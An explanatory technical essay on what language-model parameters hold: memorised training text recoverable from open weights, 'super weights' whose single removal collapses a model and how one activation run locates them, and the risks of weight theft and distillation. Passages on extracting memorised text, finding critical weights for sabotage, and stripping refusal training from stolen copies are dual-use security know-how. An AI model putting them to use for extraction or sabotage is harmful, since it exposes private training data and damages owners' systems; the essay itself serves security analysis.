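Pretraining raises the probability of the exact words in the training data, so the parameters end up storing some passages more or less word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise.

The researchers trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Because the sequences are random, a model can predict a particular one better than chance only by memorising it. As the researchers added more sequences, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the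 average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could hold about 56 megabytes, and a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. The 15 trillion tokens used to train one such model take up around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so a model of this size can't keep most of its training text verbatim.

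Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits for models that had to memorise random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, measured using made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, the adapter with 12,288 parameters described earlier could hold about 3 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. A real adapter usually covers many matrices, so it could hold more. A company that fine-tunes an adapter on confidential records should therefore treat the adapter file as confidential too.

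When Morris and colleagues switched from random sequences to real text, they found that models memorised less of each sequence and became better at predicting unseen text once the training data exceeded what the models could hold. With enough data, the models reproduced training passages no more often than new ones. The researchers had carefully removed duplicates, whereas ordinary training data repeats popular passages many times. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that this repetition makes memorisation more likely, and reports earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

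### Books inside open-weight models

A model can memorise a whole book even if the average amount it memorises per book is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are public. They slid a window of 100 tokens along each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens.

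Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, passed this test for only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the 200 came from. But for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the memorised passages covered about 96.3% of the text. The researchers got the model to regenerate almost the entire book from six tokens, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The model had memorised little of most other books, and smaller models generally memorised less.

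To rule out chance matches, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing reached the threshold. The model has no access to its training data after training, so the text it reproduces must be in its parameters.

The threshold of 0.1% misses a good deal of memorised text. A follow-up, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), set a separate threshold for each book by comparing it with a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.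 The other memorised passages had measurably affected the parameters but were too improbable to appear in practice. Producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take, on average, more than twice the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The comparison with unseen text also helps avoid overstating memorisation. The same study tested OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from newer entries. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, but also 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

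### What a copy of the parameters reveals

Memorisation happens early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia, a language model with public checkpoints, could reproduce more than 80% of the sequences it would memorise by step 10,000. Intermediate checkpoints can therefore also expose training text, even if the developer never meant to release them.

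Later training stages may hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) found that the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced passages from books, while the Instruct version hardly did so. Some further fine-tuning restored most of the memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) recovered long stretches of books from four companies' closed commercial models. A chatbot that refuses to recite a document may therefore still have it in its parameters.

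Someone who has copied the parameters can find that text much more easily than an ordinary user. The developer's output filters and request limits no longer apply. The thief can also calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any passage in a single run, instead of waiting for the model to produce it. If a hospital trained a model on patients' letters, a thief who had one of those letters, or a good guess at its wording, might be able to confirm that it was in the training data even if no prompt would make the model reproduce it.

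This works only for text that affected the parameters strongly enough. Morris and colleagues predict that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, a simple loss-based test can't distinguish an average training passage from a new one. A thief who has no candidate text can also recover only what the model can be made to generate. A developer can estimate exposure in advance by running the same calculations on its own training documents and on similar documents it left out. A low score is only partly reassuring, because a different prompt or a longer opening may extract more text. Cooper and colleagues recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

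## Which parameters a model cannot work without

Researchers have set half of a large language model's weights to zero and lost almost no accuracy, but others have ruined a language model by setting a single weight to zero. A parameter's importance here means the damage caused by removing it.

In the nine-parameter network, a small weight can matter more than a large one. For the input (1, 2), the network's answer is 3.5. Hidden unit 2's weight on input 2 is only 0.5, but setting it to zero lowers the answer to 0.5. The output weight on hidden unit 1 is four times as large, yet setting it to zero changes nothing, because hidden unit 1's activation is 0. For the input (4, 1), both weights matter. Setting the smaller one to zero lowers the answer from 13 to 11.5, and setting the larger one to zero lowers it to 11. Because the damage depends on the input, researchers measure it over many texts.

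A weight's size is also partly arbitrary. The rescaling of hidden unit 2 turns its weight of 0.5 into 1 without changing any answer, but removing that weight does the same damage as before.

A parameter's importance also differs from its usefulness in further training. A model may depend on the parameter's current value and perform worse when a developer adjusts it.

### How much a model can lose

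Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. A pruning method gives every weight a score and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The traditional score is the weight's size, ignoring its sign. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the size by the strength of the signal that reaches the weight:

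score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here w is the weight, x is its input for a given token, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of x² over all the tokens in 128 sample passages. Removing the weight changes the receiving unit's total by w × x for each token. The squares of these changes add up to w² × ‖x‖², which is the square of the score. The score therefore measures how much the unit's total changes when only that weight is removed.

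Suppose hidden unit 2 has weights of 1 and 0.5, and usually receives about 1 from input 1 and about 10 from input 2. The first weight's score would be one fifth of the second's, so the method would remove the first weight even though it is larger.

The method, called Wanda, removes the same share of weights from every unit and leaves the rest unchanged. It resembles Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that estimated how much each removal would raise the whole network's loss. Wanda estimates only the effect on each unit's own total, which takes little enough computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters.

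When Wanda removed half the weights of Meta's LLaMA-65B, the model's average score on seven tests fell from 66.97% to 66.67%. Pruning by size alone lowered it to 62.74%. The smaller LLaMA-7B lost more, falling from 59.99% to 54.21% with Wanda and to 46.94% with pruning by size. The loss depends on both how many weights are removed and which ones. Some GPUs run faster if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, but forcing Wanda to follow this pattern cut LLaMA-7B's average to 48.53%, even though it still removed half the weights.

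Sun, Liu and colleagues did not prune the embedding table or the final layer, which together hold about 1% of the parameters. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites an earlier study that removed 30–50% of weights without retraining before performance suddenly collapsed.

Because so many weights are expendable, a fault that zeroes a few of them at random usually doesn't noticeably change the model's answers. An owner who checks only those answers is unlikely to detect the fault.

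### Super weights

A few weights are essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B could no longer write coherent text after they removed one particular weight out of about 7 billion. They called it a super weight.

They measured the damage by accuracy on seven tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 6 equally likely tokens.

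| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

An average of 35% is roughly what guessing would achieve, because most of the tests offer a choice of answers. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage itself, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, but removing all of them lowered the average by less than one point.

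Yu and colleagues found super weights in nine open models. Most had three or fewer, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 model had six. Two earlier compression methods from other researchers already protected these weights. AWQ scales up Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12 before rounding, and SqueezeLLM consistently includes super weights among the values it stores at higher precision. Neither method was designed with super weights in mind, so this is independent evidence that these weights matter.

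### From one weight to a huge activation

Super weights act through two features of current transformers. One is the feed-forward layer, which in Llama and many other models has three matrices (gate, up and down) instead of two. The gate and up matrices each turn a token's activations into a longer list of numbers. The model applies an activation function to the gate's list, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down matrix converts the result back to the original length. A channel is one position in a token's list of activations.

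The other feature is the skip connection. The attention and feed-forward parts of a block add their outputs to the token's activations instead of replacing them. A large number in one channel therefore stays there until a later block cancels it.

In Llama-7B, the super weight works as follows:

1. In the third block, multiplying the gate's list by the up matrix's list produces an unusually large number at entry 7,003.
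2. The super weight is the number in the down matrix that connects entry 7,003 to channel 3,968. It amplifies the large entry into an enormous activation.
3. Skip connections carry this activation through the following blocks at the same size, whatever the prompt.
4. When the model chooses the next token, the effect is to make filler such as "the" and punctuation less likely.

Removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the", and made a full stop five times as likely and a comma ten times as likely. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the removal, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

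Removing the weight shrank the activation by 75%, which is strong evidence that the two are linked. The smaller activation explains only part of the damage, though. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation to its original size, average accuracy rose to about 50%, regaining less than half of what the model had lost, and perplexity was still 721. The weight also affects the same channel for every other token, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

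Researchers also tried multiplying super weights by factors of up to 3, and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy. Llama-7B's score on a set of science questions rose from 94.6% to 95.4%. A model that collapses without its super weight can therefore tolerate some change in the weight's value.

### How one run finds a super weight

Finding a super weight does not require testing billions of removals. Each output of the down matrix is a sum of products:

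y_j = w_j1 × x_1 + w_j2 × x_2 + …

If one input x_k and its weight w_jk are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum, and y_j is approximately w_jk × x_k. Someone looking for the weight can run the model on one prompt and record the largest input and output of the down matrix in every layer. In a layer where both spike, k is the position of the input spike and j is the position of the output spike. They then set w_jk to zero and repeat this until the spikes are mostly gone.

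The method needs access to the model's activations. An ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have that access, but anyone with a copy of the parameters does, including an attacker planning to flip critical bits. For open models, even the one run may be unnecessary, because Apple, where the researchers worked, has published the coordinates. Fine-tuning did not move the super weights in Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-2-7B-chat, so a company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret has probably not hidden where its super weights are.

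### A replication on ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services repeated the removal on ten models. They used positions from Yu and colleagues' work for five models and removed the two largest weights in the down matrices for the other five. ARC-Easy, one of their tests, consists of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
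|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Five other models | 2 largest in each | Almost unchanged | Within 0.5 points |

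All five models with published positions collapsed on the perplexity test. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, and the two OLMo models predicted text about that badly.

OLMo-7B nevertheless answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. The test picks whichever of four fixed answers has the lowest perplexity, so a model can pass it without being able to write a sentence. Even if all four answers become thousands of times less probable, the right one may still be the most probable. The researchers removed only two of the four positions that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, and removing the other two might have lowered the score further.

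In the five unaffected models, too, a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing them from Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but this evidence does not establish that. They did not look for activation spikes in these five models, so they may have removed the wrong weights.

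Later work gives some reason to suspect this of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's huge activations to a feed-forward layer in the second block, where a single column of the down matrix dominates the output. The study did not remove individual weights from that column, so it is still unknown whether the model has a super weight.

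### Weights that larger models depend on

Yu and colleagues' published list stops at models with about 30 billion parameters. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) tested models with up to 405 billion, using whole rows of weights instead of single weights. In the early layer where the huge activation first appears, it chose the five rows of both the gate and up matrices that produced the largest entries for the token that marks the start of a text. In Llama-3-8B, these rows contain 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

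Setting these rows to zero cut Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. The larger Llama-3.1-405B fell further, from 81.3% to 38.1%, although the five rows are only 0.00004% of its parameters. When Oh and colleagues instead kept the five rows and zeroed everything else in the two matrices, Llama-3.1-405B still scored 76.4%, despite losing thousands of times as many weights.

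Other models withstand this kind of damage better. Mixtral, a mixture of experts from the French company Mistral, got considerably worse but did not break down completely when the researchers zeroed 50 rows. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models that each lost their strongest channel. LLaDA-8B, a language model that does not generate text strictly from left to right, collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4 points on a small set of school mathematics problems, ending at 79%. No single channel dominates in Llama-3.1-8B, so removing the strongest leaves others of similar size.

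### Training only the important weights

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might seem an efficient way to fine-tune a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the two OLMo models, using training questions from ARC-Easy. The results for OLMo-1B were:

| What they trained | Parameters trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
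| Top-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the same down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training only the top-ranked weights reduced the model to guessing, whereas training the same number of random weights in the same matrices improved it. The researchers explain that the top-ranked weights act as strong amplifiers, and the rest of the network is fitted to their existing values. About a third of the trained weights changed by more than 10% while everything around them stayed fixed. LoRA, by contrast, adjusts a whole matrix together in small, coordinated steps.

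The comparison has weaknesses. The random control is a single run on the smaller model. The paper describes the trained weights as the largest in the model in one place and as the published super weights in another. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so a set of 100 or more must consist mostly of other weights. The experiment does show that a high rank for importance or size is no reason to expect a weight to be useful in training.

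Ordinary fine-tuning can leave super weights unchanged. The usual form of LoRA in these experiments changed only attention matrices and raised OLMo-1B's accuracy to 66.88%.

### Super experts

In a mixture of experts, many feed-forward sub-networks, called experts, share the work. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few that are not expendable, which they called super experts. They recorded the largest output of every expert's down matrix and classed an expert as super if that output was in the top 0.5%, was more than a tenth of the highest value in the model, and came from a layer where huge activations form.

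Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba, has 3 super experts out of 6,144. Removing them lowered its average accuracy on nine tests from 70.22% to 55.00%, and its score on school mathematics from 89.61% to 42.38%. Removing randomly chosen experts had no measurable effect. The super experts were the same before and after the later stages of training, and across ordinary web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions.

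DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was damaged far more. Removing 10 of its 15,677 experts lowered its average on five difficult tests from 75.64% to 1.81%. It solved none of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and only 4% of those in Math-500, another mathematics test. Yet its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, whereas OLMo-7B's perplexity rose enormously while its multiple-choice accuracy mostly held up. A likely reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct text before each token, while a reasoning model works from thousands of tokens it has written itself, so one early error can make everything after it wrong. An operator who checked a damaged model with only one kind of test could therefore conclude that it was fine.

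Removing an expert deletes millions of weights, so these results do not establish that any single weight is critical. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post on the company blog of Ceramic AI, adapted Yu and colleagues' search to several open mixtures of experts. Every model had spikes that pointed to candidate super weights, but only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text without those weights. Its three critical weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had found.

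Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. One run can therefore produce false candidates, and only removing a weight shows whether it is critical. Without its critical weights, Qwen3 still scored above chance on a multiple-choice test, for much the same reason as OLMo-7B.

Developers normally train a router to spread tokens evenly, which may stop any one expert from becoming indispensable. Qwen3's developers enforced this balance across much larger batches than usual, giving individual experts more room to specialise. Wesel suggests that this is why Qwen3 is different, but he did not test the idea because doing so would require expensive training runs.

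### Where massive activations come from

Super weights and super experts produce huge values, which researchers call massive activations. Several papers from 2026 examine how these activations arise and what they do in the model.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks create the massive activation, skip connections preserve it through the middle of the network, and one or a few late blocks cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, it arises in the feed-forward part of the second block, which is also where Yu and colleagues found that model's super weight.

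The effect depends more on a token's position than on its meaning. In every model tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when they came first in a text, but rarely did so elsewhere. The first token can draw information only from itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This shifts its activations towards a pattern that the feed-forward layer strongly amplifies.

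Mao and colleagues narrowed the trigger down to one channel. In Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 for the first token of a random text, while every other channel was below 2. When they fed the layer random numbers, moving the largest one into channel 894 produced a massive activation, but moving it into either of two other channels did not. They also dispute part of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' mathematical account, because it relies on a simplification that held approximately in only one of the six models they examined.

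Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the feed-forward weights are the main cause in Qwen3-4B, but that the normalisation step just before them also helps set the size of the result.

Chance largely determines which channel ends up with the massive activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed for training, and the three strongest channels were different in each. In one version, they were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Knowing a model's design is therefore not enough to find these channels, but an early checkpoint could reveal them. The activations grew larger with less weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

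### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little information. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must add up to 100%. When none of those tokens is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available.

In fully trained models, massive activations contribute to attention sinks. Normalisation divides a token's activations by their overall size, so one enormous value shrinks all the others almost to nothing. The first token then looks nearly the same in every text, which makes it an easy target for attention. Su and colleagues found that removing super experts made the sinks collapse, and Wesel found that removing Qwen3's super weights reduced attention to the first token.

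But sinks can form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
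| Trained gate on attention outputs | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The second and third designs have far smaller activations and at least as many sinks. The fourth has few sinks and no massive activations, because the gate can reduce a head's output when it isn't useful. All four predict text about equally well, so a standard model's dependence on massive activations is a by-product of its design and training. A developer might be able to train a model without this weak point, but the study did not test whether the alternative models had super weights.

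Removing the sinks entirely from an existing model may still be a mistake. Shi and colleagues weakened them moderately in Qwen3-4B by masking some of the inputs to attention, and accuracy rose slightly, from 53.77% to 54.32% on one broad set of exam questions. They conclude that sinks are useful and that the aim should be to make them less dominant.

### Importance by component

The evidence is much stronger for some parts of a model than for others.

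| Component | Likely damage from losing a few parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Mostly limited to the tokens affected | Indirect |
| Attention | Usually small | Moderate |
| Feed-forward | From none to total collapse | Strong |
| Normalisation | Potentially large, since each scale affects a whole channel | Indirect |
| Router | Potentially large in a few layers | Indirect |
| Late layers | Often smaller than in early layers | Mixed |

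Zeroing a row of the embedding table harms the model's performance only on texts where that row's token appears or should appear, so the loss of a rare token's row could go unnoticed.

None of these studies found a single attention weight whose loss ruins a model. Every super weight that Yu and colleagues list is in a down matrix. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which searched for critical neurons by disturbing them, also found them mainly in the outputs of down matrices. Disrupting a small set of these neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse suddenly once the disruption passed a certain point.

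A normalisation scale multiplies one channel for every token. Setting it to zero has the same effect as deleting every weight in the next matrix that multiplies that channel. The contrast between LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the damage would depend on the channel.

The router matters because a super expert can act only on the tokens it receives. In the layer of Mixtral where massive activations begin, Oh and colleagues found that the router gave one expert nearly all the probability for the start token. This is apparently the expert that Su and colleagues identified as Mixtral's only super expert. The two papers number it differently because one counts layers and experts from 1 and the other from 0. Changing the router to send the start token elsewhere could do as much harm as deleting the expert, though neither team tested this.

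Findings about late layers conflict. Su and colleagues saw extreme outputs from some experts near the end of the network, but these did not create massive activations and mattered less. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that critical neurons concentrate in a model's outer layers, and one of OLMo-7B's four published super weights is in layer 24 of 32. Late layers also contain the weights that cancel the massive activation. If those weights failed, the activation would reach the last normalisation step and drown out the channels the model needs to choose its next word.

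## Why whole sets of parameters are worth stealing

Removing a single weight can ruin a language model, but stealing a single weight would gain a thief nothing. Llama-7B's super weight is useless without the billions of others that training fitted around it. A thief wants the complete set, and the argument for keeping that set secret has four premises:

1. With the architecture, the parameters are enough to run the model.
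2. They are costly to make and cheap to copy.
3. Their owner cannot recall a copy, and whoever holds one is free of the owner's safeguards.
4. No other route gives a rival as much for less.

The claim about other routes is the most doubtful, because a rival can also train its own model on the target's answers, learn the developer's methods, or wait for someone to publish a comparable model.

### Running a stolen model

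According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights can use it with only the architecture and enough computing power for inference. The shapes of the tables reveal much of the architecture, and the thief can test guesses about the rest, because a language model with the wrong activation function will usually produce nonsense. In 2024, RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5 for 750,000 words.

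A price per token doesn't include the cost of getting started, though. The thief has to find the machines, adapt software to the stolen design and hire people to keep it running. For the largest models, finding the machines is an obstacle. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes about 10 trillion parameters for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic does not offer to the general public. At one byte each, those parameters would fill the memory of 125 GPUs with 80 GB each, leaving no room for activations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a GPU of about this size rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Renting 125 of them would cost the thief $4,500 to $9,000 a day.

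Few individuals could afford this, but a government or a large company could. The thief can also operate at a smaller scale than the developer. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's computers draw an estimated 0.5 to 1 gigawatt to serve all its customers, while a thief may have only itself to serve. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a country that can't buy enough advanced chips to train such a model may still have enough to run it.

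A thief without the GPUs to run a stolen model can still sell the files or post them online. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that anyone who can run the weights has a working model at once, without doing their own research.

### The cost of training and the cost of copying

The most expensive training run to date cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts such estimates up to July 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The estimates cover hardware and energy but not salaries. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, which would make the full cost about 1.4 to 2 times as high. The same study forecast that the largest runs would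 cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Companies' total spending is far higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that presumably went to serving customers.

Copying the result takes an afternoon. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

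8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

One gigabit (a billion bits) per second is an ordinary speed for an office connection. At that speed, transferring the gpt-oss-120b file would take under nine minutes, and transferring a model with 10 trillion one-byte parameters would take about 22 hours.

These times assume that nobody notices or slows the transfer. RAND argues that the size of frontier models helps the defender, because a terabyte leaving a building is easier to spot than a short document. If the developer let only one megabit per second out of the servers that hold the weights, the 2.2 hours would become 93 days. But that limit would not stop an insider who can plug in a drive, and a terabyte fits on one smaller than a phone. A model's size also has little effect on the price of a copy.

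A model's development cost also doesn't exactly measure its value to a thief. A model that cost $300 million may be worth much less to a thief who cannot sell access to it openly, and someone who only wants a model's answers can often buy them. But developers don't sell every kind of access to everyone. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China, and no customer can buy the right to run its models unsupervised.

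### No recall and no supervision

A developer can respond to misuse of a model on its own service by blocking the request, banning the account or changing the model overnight, but it can do none of this to a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

People who disagree on much else in this field agree that developers lose control of weights once they are released. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that released weights cannot be withdrawn and that it is very difficult to monitor how people use them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from technology companies in favour of publishing parameters, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Both statements concern models that developers publish on purpose, but they apply equally to stolen ones.

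A stolen copy does keep one safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This offers little protection, because users can get around such built-in safeguards with further training or carefully chosen prompts (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

The law can still reach some copies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous open-weight model would work well enough in practice, because ordinary users get such models from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and a court can order those companies to stop. The same reasoning would apply to stolen weights posted online, and court orders might keep them away from most businesses. But Amodei replies to such proposals that the people most likely to use a model for an attack are not legitimate US businesses. The commentary also accepts that American law cannot easily reach facilities abroad.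 And if a thief keeps the model on private machines, a court has no platform or hosting company to act against.

### Training on another model's answers

The cheapest alternative to theft is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can do it without breaking into anything by sending prompts to the teacher's public service and saving the replies.

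Suppose a rival can't see the parameters of the nine-parameter network, the teacher, but can query it with (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and gets the outputs 3.5, 6.5 and 5. A much simpler student, which computes 3 times the first input plus 1.5 times the second minus 2.5, fits all three perfectly. For the input (4, 1), however, the student outputs 11, while the teacher and any exact copy of its nine parameters output 13. Hidden unit 1 was inactive for all three of the rival's queries, so it contributed nothing to the outputs that the student was fitted to.

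Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns and brings the number of accused companies to seven.

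| Company | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days, June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April |
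| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Not every exchange became a training example. Most of Zhipu's requests were for cleaning up answers it had already collected, and several companies had Claude grade other models' work. The totals are therefore a better measure of how hard the companies tried than of how much Claude contributed to their models.

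On 8 September 2026, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

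The claim that distillation is the "core" goes further than the advisory's evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a count of tokens can't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. The memory tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, follow a published research design and could hardly have come from Claude's answers. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself said the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

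China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Its statement, carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), calls the charges groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US took action. The ministry also accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

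The ministry had issued an earlier denial in July, over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in its introduction to a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the ministry flatly denied any distillation from US models while arguing that both countries do it widely. The claim that both countries do it widely may be true, but it isn't evidence for the denial.

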